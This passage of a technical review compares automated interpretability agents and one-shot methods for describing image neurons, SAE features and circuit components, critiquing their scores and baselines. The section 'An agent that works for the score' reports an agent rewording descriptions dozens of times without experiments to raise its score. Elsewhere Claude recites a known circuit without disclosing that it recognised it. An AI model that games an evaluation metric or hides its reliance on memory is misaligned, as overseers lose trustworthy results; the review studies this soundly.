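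MAIA sometimes beat every other method. For example, its description of one ResNet-50 neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", scored highest of the five. Someone who wants the best description of each neuron could therefore run both MAIA and a cheap method and keep whichever description scores higher. Scoring would cost little, because SigLIP alone estimated the correlation with only about 15% more error than the human study.

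### One word, a list or a sentence

The raters did not judge the weighted lists of concepts that Linear Explanations normally produces. The researchers tested those lists only automatically. The lists averaged 4.66 concepts on ResNet-50 and 1.82 on ViT-B-16. Using a list instead of a single concept raised the correlation from 0.241 to 0.377 on ResNet-50 and from 0.297 to 0.349 on ViT-B-16. The larger gain on ResNet-50 makes sense if its neurons respond to more unrelated things, as the researchers believe.

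A list may predict activations well and still be the less useful description. Someone who reads a weighted list of snowmobile, ski and sled has to work out that the common element may be snow, and can't be sure whether a snowy forest would activate the neuron. A sentence can state the common element, as well as a colour or a relation between objects that isn't on any list. But a list can include weaker, unrelated responses and their relative strength, which a sentence about one theme would leave out. Researchers could test which helps more by giving people one or the other and asking them to predict which new images activate the neuron. The San Diego raters only marked whether a concept was present.

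The format of the study may also have hurt MAIA's results. Judging by the published examples, the raters probably saw only its short labels and not the longer descriptions, which could have included other things that activate the neuron. The researchers warn that workers without special knowledge may favour simple descriptions over complex ones. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 descriptions and 0.19 for the ViT-B-16 ones. It was 0.40 in the trial with ImageNet classes, and 0.77 when three of the researchers rated images from that trial themselves. If MAIA's phrases are harder to apply than single words, raters will make more errors on them, which will lower its correlation.

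The automatic ranking suggests this isn't the main problem, since MAIA also scored below CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations when SigLIP was used as the judge. But the study covers only late layers of two ImageNet classifiers, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. The researchers think methods based on language models might do better on SAE features, which tend to respond to one thing and so are easier to describe from only the inputs that activate them most.

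## Features of language models: SAGE's reported win and a tie with Delphi

SAE features should suit agents better than image-classifier neurons do, partly because an agent can write its own test sentences instead of relying on an image generator. Several groups have built agents for these features, with conflicting results. SAGE, an agent from November 2025, scored higher than Neuronpedia's labels at almost every layer in its test. Another agent, by Parkhamchuk and Payne, did no better than Delphi, EleutherAI's one-shot pipeline. The two tests used different backbones and baselines, but the choice of score probably explains much of the difference in results. SAGE's lead was largest when descriptions were scored on text written from them, a method that favors narrow descriptions. The comparison with Delphi relied mostly on detection and fuzzing, which favor broad descriptions more than that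 method does.

### How SAGE tests its hypotheses

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, divide the work among an explainer, a designer, an analyzer and a reviewer. All four are GPT-5 with different instructions. The agent handles each feature as follows:

1. The explainer reads the ten texts that activate the feature most and writes four hypotheses. At least one has to concern inputs that should leave the feature inactive.
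2. The designer writes a test text for each hypothesis.
3. Ordinary software runs the text through the language model and returns the feature's activation.
4. The analyzer compares the activation with the prediction. It can accept the hypothesis, reject it, reword it, or keep it and ask for a different test.
5. When no hypotheses remain open, or the agent runs out of turns, the reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence. It can order more tests, and then it combines the accepted hypotheses into one description.

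Several hypotheses can survive, so a description can have more than one part. This helps with features that respond to unrelated things.

Testing led SAGE to a narrower explanation than Neuronpedia's for one feature of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. Neuronpedia's label was about English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE found that "won't" and "don't" didn't activate the feature, and concluded that it responds to "can't". A one-shot method can't rule out other contractions if its exemplars contain only one.

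In another of the paper's examples, the tests added less. Neuronpedia's label for a feature of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, mentioned multithreading and locks in program code. SAGE confirmed that the feature is active on such code and inactive on a sentence about a door lock, but few readers of the original label would have expected the door-lock sentence to activate it.

### SAGE against Neuronpedia

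Han and colleagues took ten random features from each of four layers in three models, or 120 features, and scored each feature's description in two ways. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the description. A sentence counts as a success if the feature's peak activation on it exceeds half the highest activation among the ten exemplars. For predictive accuracy, a language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation on each token in texts that the agent has not seen. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

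| Model | Layer | Generative: Neuronpedia | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: Neuronpedia | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
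| | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

SAGE led in all 12 rows on generative accuracy. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen 1 time in 4,096, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck. Its size at any one layer is much less certain. The largest gain in the paper, 458%, is a rise from 0.12 to 0.67 at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B. It was measured on only ten features, and the percentage is so large partly because the starting score was very low.

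Averaged over the 12 rows, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. The gain in predictive accuracy is smaller but more convincing, because generative accuracy has two problems as a test of an agent.

First, the score favours narrow descriptions. Suppose a feature activates at 40 on "can't" and at 15 on "won't" and "don't", so a sentence needs a token above 20 to succeed. The description "can't" would score 1, while "can't, won't and don't" would score about a third if the sentences used the three words equally often, even though it covers more of what activates the feature. Second, SAGE runs almost exactly this test while developing its descriptions. In every round, it writes text from a hypothesis and checks whether the text activates the feature strongly.

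Predictive accuracy resembles SAGE's own experiments less, but it provides little evidence about texts that never activate the feature. The test texts come from groups with high, medium and low activations, so the score mostly measures whether a description picks out the right token in a text that does activate the feature. SAGE's average lead on this score was 0.12 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.07 for Gemma-2-2B, but only 0.02 for Qwen3-4B.

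### Did the backbones match?

Han and colleagues write that SAGE and the baseline both used GPT-5, which would rule out a stronger underlying model as the reason for SAGE's lead. However, they call the baseline Neuronpedia and do not describe how they generated any new labels for it. They also mention that Neuronpedia's labels come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 4.5. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* gives an example of a poor Neuronpedia label, which was written by GPT-4o mini. If SAGE was compared with stored labels like that one, part of its gain comes from using GPT-5.

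SAGE and the one-shot method certainly had different token budgets. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that SAGE used about 796,000 tokens per feature, while a one-shot label can take fewer than a thousand. Nobody tested the one-shot method with a comparable number of candidate descriptions and a scorer to choose among them.

Liu, Li and colleagues also retested SAGE on 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, using a score that penalizes narrow descriptions. For each description, a language model writes two sets of prompts. The first set fits the description and should activate the feature. The second contains near misses, which are close in meaning but fall outside the description and should not activate the feature. If a near miss activates the feature, the description is probably too narrow.

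The researchers compared SAGE with their own agent, DAFI, which runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on the same model.

| Method | Features | Fitting prompts that activate | Near misses that stay inactive | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 84.6% | 72.8% | 0.80 million |
| DAFI, first pass | 100 | 83.8% | 80.4% | – |
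| DAFI, after refinement | 100 | 91.6% | 91.2% | 0.76 million |
| Claude Code, no budget limit | 25 | 97.6% | 90.7% | 13.3 million |

More than a quarter of the near misses activated the feature that SAGE had described. This fits the San Diego researchers' complaint that MAIA, another agent, writes descriptions that are too narrow. Before any refinement, DAFI's first pass did about as well as SAGE on prompts that fit the description and better on near misses. The first pass may select the best of several candidates, so it could be closer to Transluce's method of sampling many descriptions than to a single answer. Even so, the result suggests that a current model can match SAGE without a long investigation.

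DAFI's own loop then added about 8 points on fitting prompts and 11 on near misses. Some of that gain is real, but some probably comes from tuning to the test, because the agent sees these same scores after each round, revises whatever falls below 80%, and keeps its best round.

The loop also rarely needed a new search for inputs. In one version of the experiment, DAFI began by running all 255,994 ordinary tokens in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, and it asked for further scans for only five of the 100 features. Those scans could still find activating inputs that a fixed scan of single tokens would miss. One feature was inactive on every token by itself, but when the agent put "Despite" in front, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless".

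### Baselines from inside the agent

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) controlled for the backbone more clearly in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. They had one language model write a one-shot label for each feature of a Gemma-2 model and then refine it up to four times. They ranked the five labels by seven measures and counted how often a refined one came first.

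| Backbone | One-shot label first | A refined label first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently beats the baseline, but they compare a single one-shot label with four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would come first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label came first almost twice as often as the 20% expected by chance, so refinement seems to have made the typical description worse.

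The loop did fix some labels. One feature's exemplars had informal French in common, but its original label was about knowledge and technology troubleshooting and didn't mention French. All four refined labels did. A fair test would rank one refined label against one unrefined label, or four against four. Refinement also cost 34 times as much as a one-shot label, though only $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini.

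*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies MLP neurons instead of SAE features. Its system splits a first description into separate conditions, groups the similar ones, and refines the description of each group. Refinement compares eight candidates per round, for up to five rounds, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The baseline was the same system without refinement. Refinement raised the correlation between predicted and true activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in each of the 12 combinations of model and layer.

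NeuronScope does not choose its own experiments, so it is not an interpretability agent in the strict sense. Its gain may come simply from generating more candidates. The refined version gets up to 40 for each group of conditions, and Choi and colleagues had already found that scores rise with the number of independently written candidates. The NeuronScope paper lacks the baseline that would test this, 40 independent candidates with the same scorer. It compares its descriptions with ones from the Transluce method only by printing them side by side.

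### Faults in Delphi's descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne first studied the baseline's errors, then designed their agent around them. They did the work in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, had Delphi describe each one, and wrote their own descriptions for comparison. A good description had to cover most of the feature's activations, take no more than two short sentences, hold up in edge cases, have clear boundaries, and state any clear effect on the model's output.

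Nineteen of Delphi's 50 descriptions, or 38%, failed at least one criterion.

| Fault | Descriptions | Example | Tools the agent received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern around paragraph breaks | Tests on new sentences, examples of weak activations and of inactive text |
| Effect on output missed | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications | A list of the tokens the feature promotes, steering |
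| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" | Scores during the investigation, repeated revision |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for time information in event announcements | A way to save findings and recall them |

The 38% figure depends heavily on the criteria. Seven of the faults were about output, and Delphi had little chance of avoiding them because it doesn't use the tokens a feature promotes. Another three descriptions were unclear but technically correct. The other nine, 18% of the 50, misidentified what activates the feature or got its limits badly wrong. The sample is also small and not random, and the people who judged the descriptions had written the alternatives.

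The most useful tool let the agent write four kinds of test: sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that should not, matched pairs that differ in one element, and sentences designed to disprove its current hypothesis. One feature, for example, responds to recorded evidence. "Video" seemed to describe it well until the agent tried sentences about music videos, which did not activate the feature.

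Tests like these don't require an agent. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also found that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad. To correct this, it uses similarity search to find sentences that are close to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. A one-shot method could receive such sentences along with its exemplars.

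### Twenty-seven features

Delphi and the agent used the same model to write their descriptions, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, which also did the scoring. The comparison covers 27 features and averages three scores. Detection and fuzzing test whether a judge can use the description to recognise activating passages and tokens, respectively. The third score uses embeddings, numerical representations of meaning, to check whether the description is closer to activating text than to other text.

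| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

Delphi's lead of 2.2 points is too small to mean much with 27 features and no published standard errors. Each method won on 13 features, but the agent's average was lower because it lost by larger margins than it won by. The agent's loop and far larger budget brought no measurable gain. Its runs used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens and cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so explaining all 16,000 features of this one SAE would cost about $6,000 to $27,000.

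The human experts did much worse, averaging 14 points below the agent overall. The post's summary makes the gap with the agent look like 24 points because it compares the experts' detection score of 58% with overall averages of 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi.

These experts were interpretability researchers who could test prompts on Neuronpedia and steer the model by amplifying or suppressing a feature as it wrote. Their descriptions followed the five criteria. The descriptions' embedding scores almost matched those of the other methods, so nearly all of the gap comes from detection and fuzzing, where a language model applies the description as a rule.

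### "So far"

A fuller description can score lower. Delphi described one feature as the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' description scored 59%, though it also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature.

Detection scores are normally the average of two shares, the activating passages that the judge accepts and the other passages that it rejects. If the judge rejected every inactive passage, a score of 97.5% means that it accepted 95% of the activating ones:

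½ × (0.95 + 1) = 0.975

So "thus far" and "to date" can make up at most 5% of the activating passages in the test. Adding them to the description could raise the score by at most 2.5 points, so a more complete description would score only slightly higher.

A score of 59% means the two shares add up to 118%. At one extreme, the judge rejected every inactive passage but accepted only 18% of the activating ones. At the other, it accepted every activating passage but rejected only 18% of the inactive ones, perhaps because it took any "so" or "to" as a match. In both cases the judge must have misapplied the description, because anyone who followed it would accept every passage with "so far". The experts' wording lowered their score by about 38 points, far more than the extra coverage could have added.

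Parkhamchuk and Payne think this is a general problem. More than 98% of a feature's activations lie below the top range, and they are much noisier than the exemplars. A description that covers them needs qualifications, which confuse the judge.

Misapplied qualifications don't explain every low score. For another feature, the experts' description, which was about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A confused judge would be guessing and should score near 50%. Scores this far below 50% mean that the judge found the described pattern more often in the inactive passages than in the activating ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the description accurate when they tested it by hand, but it may fit the sentences they tried better than the text in which the feature is usually active.

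### An agent that works for the score

Being able to score its descriptions during an investigation changed what the agent did. On the feature with the nonstandard grammatical words, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then reworded its description 45 times for a gain of 2% without running another experiment. In several other runs, it found a correct description partway through, kept revising and finished with a worse one. Parkhamchuk and Payne noticed that each new version of their instructions made the agent write more like Delphi, because such descriptions scored well. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.81 across features.

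Part of the trouble was that the agent lost track of early findings in the long record of a run and gave too much weight to the latest ones. It did better when it could save its findings and reread them before answering.

The agent's best descriptions were better than its scores suggest. Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns about television. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found the agent's descriptions shorter and easier to read than Delphi's, which tend to list tokens and activation values. The agent's wrong hypotheses were usually too specific, while Delphi's were vague and too broad. Detection with random passages lowers the score more for a hypothesis that is too specific than for one that is too broad.

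A simple script outscored both methods. It sorted features by how concentrated their activations are, tried several styles of description on each, and kept the one that scored highest. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't say how large its lead was, and its score may be inflated, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate. But the result is further evidence that picking the highest-scoring candidate is hard to beat when methods are compared on the same kind of score. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that all their approaches drifted towards gaming the score.

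### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

About 15% of the features the experts looked at were easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. For the feature that predicts words about applications, the experts' description of this effect scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. Both descriptions could be right, since detection tests only what activates a feature. The agent had two tools for finding such effects but rarely used them, because their results could not raise its score.

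Other scores do measure effects. Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, which tests how well a description captures the effects of changing a feature's activation. They found that it accounts for features that input-based scores miss.

DAFI describes both sides of a feature. To find the effect, it amplifies the feature in text that already activates it and records which next tokens become more or less likely. Liu, Li and colleagues then score the description of the effect as follows:

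output score = (increases that fit the description − decreases that fit it) ÷ (all increases)

The increases and decreases are changes in the logits, the numbers that the model turns into probabilities for the next token. Suppose amplifying a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "blue" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. "Affectionate words" fits "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Subtracting the decreases penalizes descriptions that are too broad, so "adjectives", which fits all four words, scores (6 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

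On 100 features, DAFI averaged 66.7% on the output score. Token Change, a one-shot method that describes the tokens an intervention makes more likely, averaged 27.8%. DAFI's revision loop seems to matter here, because its first attempts averaged only 32.5% on a larger set of 250 features that includes these 100. But DAFI revises against the output score, as it does against the other two, and it uses about 150 times as many tokens as Token Change, although some of those tokens go to describing the input side.

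A separate test is more reassuring, because DAFI did not optimise for it. Liu, Li and colleagues used DAFI's descriptions and scores to pick features for steering Gemma-2-2B towards a chosen concept. Over a range of cut-offs, these features steered 23% better than an unfiltered set and 31% better than features that an existing filter picked by their effects alone.

They also compared the two sides of 215 features for which both descriptions had passed, and the meanings differed in 70.7% of cases. One feature is active on tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. Another is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", with no apparent connection. The 70.7% depends on how far apart two meanings must be to count as different. A feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted" counted as different, and two researchers who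 classified 40 features independently agreed on only 70% of them. The figure is compatible with the 15% from Parkhamchuk and Payne, because many features have both a describable trigger and a different effect.

### A weak agent, a limited score or unclear features

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider three explanations for the tie. The agent may have been too weak, the scores may have a ceiling that both methods had nearly reached, or many features may have no clean description.

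The weak agent is certainly part of the reason for the tie. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost track of its findings and got stuck on bad hypotheses, which a larger model might not do. SAGE did beat its baseline with GPT-5. But a stronger model would also improve Delphi's descriptions, so it would favor the agent only if the agent's loop gained more. The judge matters too, because Haiku did all the scoring and a better judge might have followed the experts' caveats.

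Parkhamchuk and Payne take the experts' low scores as weak evidence of a ceiling. The low scores are better evidence that the scoring and the five criteria measure different things, since the experts wrote for the criteria. The script also scored higher than both automated methods, so neither had reached the ceiling. But there may be little room left for improvement, since taking the best of the three descriptions for each feature would average about 85.5%, only 1.7 points above Delphi alone.

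The third explanation is based on differences between features. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the 27 features by how much of their total activation comes from the most common token.

| Share from the most common token | Features | Best description | Agent | Delphi | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 70.0% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 89.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 70.2% |
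| 10–20% | 5 | 79.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 67.0% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 76.7% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 59.5% |

Every method does worse on features whose activations are spread over many tokens. These features may have no simple description, perhaps because the SAE has mixed several concepts in one feature or split one concept among several. But the methods would also do worse if a clear description existed but was hard to find or hard for the judge to apply.

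Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *Multi-shot AutoInterp* that hard-to-interpret SAE features may only look uninterpretable because researchers ask for an answer in one attempt. Their agents predicted the activations of these features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. The agents also found that a feature that had puzzled the researchers was active on tokens that express conceptual parallels.

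The comparison with Delphi suggests the opposite. The agent's average equals the best possible one only in the top row, so it must have had the best or joint-best description for all five of the most concentrated features. It trailed Delphi in every other group. If experiments helped most with hard features, the agent should have done best on the hard features at the bottom of the table. This is weak evidence because each of the three groups has only five features, and Haiku may have been unable to investigate the hard ones.

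A trained classifier could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could train it on several hundred labelled passages for each feature and measure how well it predicts activations on new ones. If it predicted well for a feature that every description fails to predict, the feature would have a pattern that nobody had yet described, and a better agent might find it.

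## Parts of published circuits: an agent against a one-shot method

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an agent with a one-shot method on circuits. Both ran on the same strong language model, Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic, 2025), which was not clearly the case in either test of SAE features. Both also had the same tools for finding out what each part of a circuit does. They did about equally well. This would be good evidence that the agent's loop adds little if the test were sound, but Haklay and colleagues found serious problems with the test and devote much of the paper to them.

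### Saying what each head does

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small is given the sentence about Mary and John, which ends "John gave a drink to", and predicts "Mary" as the next word. Wang and colleagues had already found the circuit, so the agent only has to explain what each head contributes, given 20 such sentences and a list of heads. In the published answer, head 9 in layer 9 (9.9 for short) is a "name mover", which attends to "Mary" from the last word of the sentence and copies the name to the output.

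One of the agent's three main tools returns a head's attention pattern, which is how strongly the head draws on each earlier token. In the first three sentences the agent examined for head 9.9, 81% to 87% of the head's attention went to the recipient's name. Another tool runs activation patching on prompts the agent writes.

The remaining tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model's last step turns the final layer's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step early, in this case to the output of a single head or MLP layer:

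p = softmax(W_U × LN(h))

Here h is the output under study, LN is the model's final normalisation, which rescales h, and W_U is the matrix that turns the result into one score per token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For head 9.9, the name the head attends to often gets a probability above 0.9, which suggests that the head makes the model more likely to output that name. The logit lens is less informative about heads that affect the answer only through later heads. For example, the heads that detect the second "John" pass on a signal about its position, which need not resemble any word.

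The agent starts with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of the sentences. In each round it analyses the latest results, writes a few hypotheses and requests experiments to distinguish between them. Its instructions require some patching. When it is satisfied, it describes the unit in one to three sentences. After it has described every unit, Claude groups the units by function, without further experiments.

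### Six circuits and three measures

Haklay and colleagues took their answers from six published analyses. The last column of the table gives the share of units in the largest published group, which is the score a system would get by giving every unit the most common role.

| Task | Model | What the model has to do | Units | Groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Name the person who receives the drink | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
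| IOI | Pythia-160M | The same | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | Add the "O" after "Chief Executive Officer" and "CE" | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Colored Objects | GPT-2 Medium | Give the colour of one of several objects in a list | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity Tracking | LLaMA-7B | Recall which object is in a given box | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

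The first list has only 18 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found, because it leaves out the backup heads.

The judge is GPT-5. It reads a description and picks the published role that fits it best from all the roles in that circuit. Haklay and colleagues then compute three measures:

- The first is the share of units whose description the judge matches to the right role.
- The second applies the judge to the description of each group. If it matches a group of four heads to "name movers" and three of them are name movers in the published analysis, the group scores 0.75. The measure is the average over groups, so a group of two heads counts as much as a group of 40.
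- The third ignores the descriptions and compares only the groupings. It pairs the system's groups with the published ones in the way that gives the most matches, and counts the share of units that fall in matching groups.

These measures are lenient for some of the circuits. In Greater-Than, the eight heads find the starting year and the four MLP layers do the comparison, so a system that only separated heads from MLP layers would get a perfect score on the third measure. In the published analysis of Acronyms, three heads are active at the capital letters of the words and five at the letters of the acronym. Claude sorts units separately for each token position, so position alone could put seven of the eight heads in the right group.

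The judge's choice is also coarse, like the unit test in FIND, because a description that is much too narrow will still fit "name mover" better than it fits "previous-token head".

### The tie

For each unit, the one-shot method used ten of the 20 prompts. The researchers ran every tool on those ten in a fixed way, with ten randomly chosen prompts for patching, and gave Claude all the results at once.

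The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 over 4.5 rounds each time it analysed a unit. Haklay and colleagues ran both methods three times on every circuit and sorted the units five times per run, giving 15 groupings for each method on each circuit. Both methods reproduced much of the published work but rarely all of it, and the agent did not consistently do better.

The agent and the one-shot method used the same backbone, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the agent's loop and its larger budget. That effect was close to zero. Giving the one-shot method an equal budget would be very unlikely to make the agent look better, so the tie is evidence against the loop, unless the scores could not detect an improvement.

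### Doubtful answers

A system loses points whenever it disagrees with the published analysis, even if that analysis is wrong. Haklay and colleagues found a likely case of this in head 2.6 of Pythia-160M. Earlier work had called it a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this behavior. When the researchers checked 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

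The label may still be partly right. In a passage with dozens of tokens, a head that attended to tokens at random would attend to the previous one far less than 42% of the time. The published label also describes the head's role in IOI sentences, where it might behave more regularly than in the ordinary text used here. The case is therefore good evidence that the label is incomplete, but weaker evidence that it is false.

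The published analysis of Entity Tracking groups 40 heads as "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 prompts. Only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the prompts. The best head did so in 90% of prompts and the worst in 2%. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first more than half of the time.

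The label did better on a third test, which replaces a head's output with one from another prompt. If the head helps to produce the right answer, the replacement should not make that answer more likely. No head failed this test on more than 18% of prompts. Many of these heads may make small or irregular contributions that add up to the published function. A label of this kind can describe the group fairly even if it is wrong for many of the heads in it, but the judge uses it to grade each head separately.

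Published analyses also tend to rest on a single prompt format, so it is unclear whether a model uses the same parts in the same way when the wording changes (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024). An agent that writes its own prompts may therefore correctly find that a head does something broader or narrower than its published role.

### Reciting the circuit from memory

Claude may also have known some of the answers before it ran any experiments. Haklay and colleagues gave it the name of the IOI circuit and the sentence about Mary and John, but no search tool, and asked for the heads and their roles. Claude named Wang and colleagues' paper and assigned at least 16 of the 18 heads correctly, though it made mistakes such as listing head 2.2 both as a previous-token head and as one that detects repeated names.

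During the analyses, Claude did not mention that it recognised the task. Most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, but one of the one-shot descriptions called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither method got every head right, although the model behind both could recite nearly the whole answer. The researchers could easily have missed the problem if they had not asked Claude directly.

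GPT-5 also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately, which creates another risk. The agent's published description of head 9.9 begins with the head's layer and number. If the judge is given that wording, it can match the description to the right role from the layer and number alone.

A model that has not memorised a circuit can still guess how it works. Claude did not recognise the Entity Tracking circuit in several attempts. But from one example, it proposed that early heads link each object to its box, later heads find the box in the question, and the last heads copy the object to the output. This is close to the published account. Circuits this simple have only a few plausible roles, so a model with a rough idea of the algorithm can often pick the right one.

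Memory and guessing help both methods, which makes a tie more likely. If Claude can name a head's role after seeing its attention pattern once, another 14 tool calls add little. A better comparison would use circuits whose answers no model could have seen, which is the aim of the benchmark built for HyVE.

### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They shuffled the numbers in each result, for example by assigning the logit lens's probabilities to random tokens, and mixed the shuffled version with the true one:

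result shown to Claude = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

They tried seven values of α from 0 to 1, with three repeats each. The accuracy of both methods barely changed up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially above that.

This does not mean that Claude could do without 70% of the evidence. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.7, "Mary" keeps 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, and a random token gets 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, so the random token comes first. If each result is shuffled separately, a different random token comes first every time, but the recipient's name is always second. Anyone who compares ten sentences can still see the pattern. It becomes harder to spot as α rises and disappears only at 1. Haklay and colleagues accept that either memory or this kind of recovery could explain the small drop at lower values.

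The drop at high values rules out simple recitation. Claude could still see the sentences and each head's number, so if it had been repeating the published role for each number, scrambling the results would have made no difference. The experiment shows that Claude needed good evidence, but not that good evidence would have been enough for a model that had never read the paper. Claude may use its memory of the circuit's contents to interpret an attention pattern, and fail when the pattern no longer resembles anything it remembers. Its instructions also told it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, which may have discouraged it from falling back on memory when those results were scrambled.

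A sharper test would label one head's true results with another head's number. If the description fit the head with that number rather than the results, it would have come from memory, not the evidence.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same thing, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has two sets of weights. The query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output weights determine what information it passes on from them. The researchers swap each set separately, run the model on 40 examples of the task, and compare its predictions for the next token with the original ones. The distance between two heads is

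distance = ½ × (√JSD after the query and key swap + √JSD after the value and output swap)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

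(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the score is −0.5, and the head probably belongs in the other group. A grouping's score is the average of its heads' scores.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.21 |
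| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.00 ± 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 ± 0.02 | −0.08 |

Greater-Than is missing, presumably because all its heads belong to one group and there is no other group to compare them with.

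The agent and the one-shot method again score almost the same, averaging −0.01 and −0.03 over the five tasks. Both score well above random groups and well below the published ones, which average 0.13. The agent does better on the two IOI circuits, and the one-shot method does better on the other three. The agent's largest lead, 0.11 on GPT-2 small, is about as large as the typical spread between groupings, and each average is based on 15 groupings from only three separate analyses.

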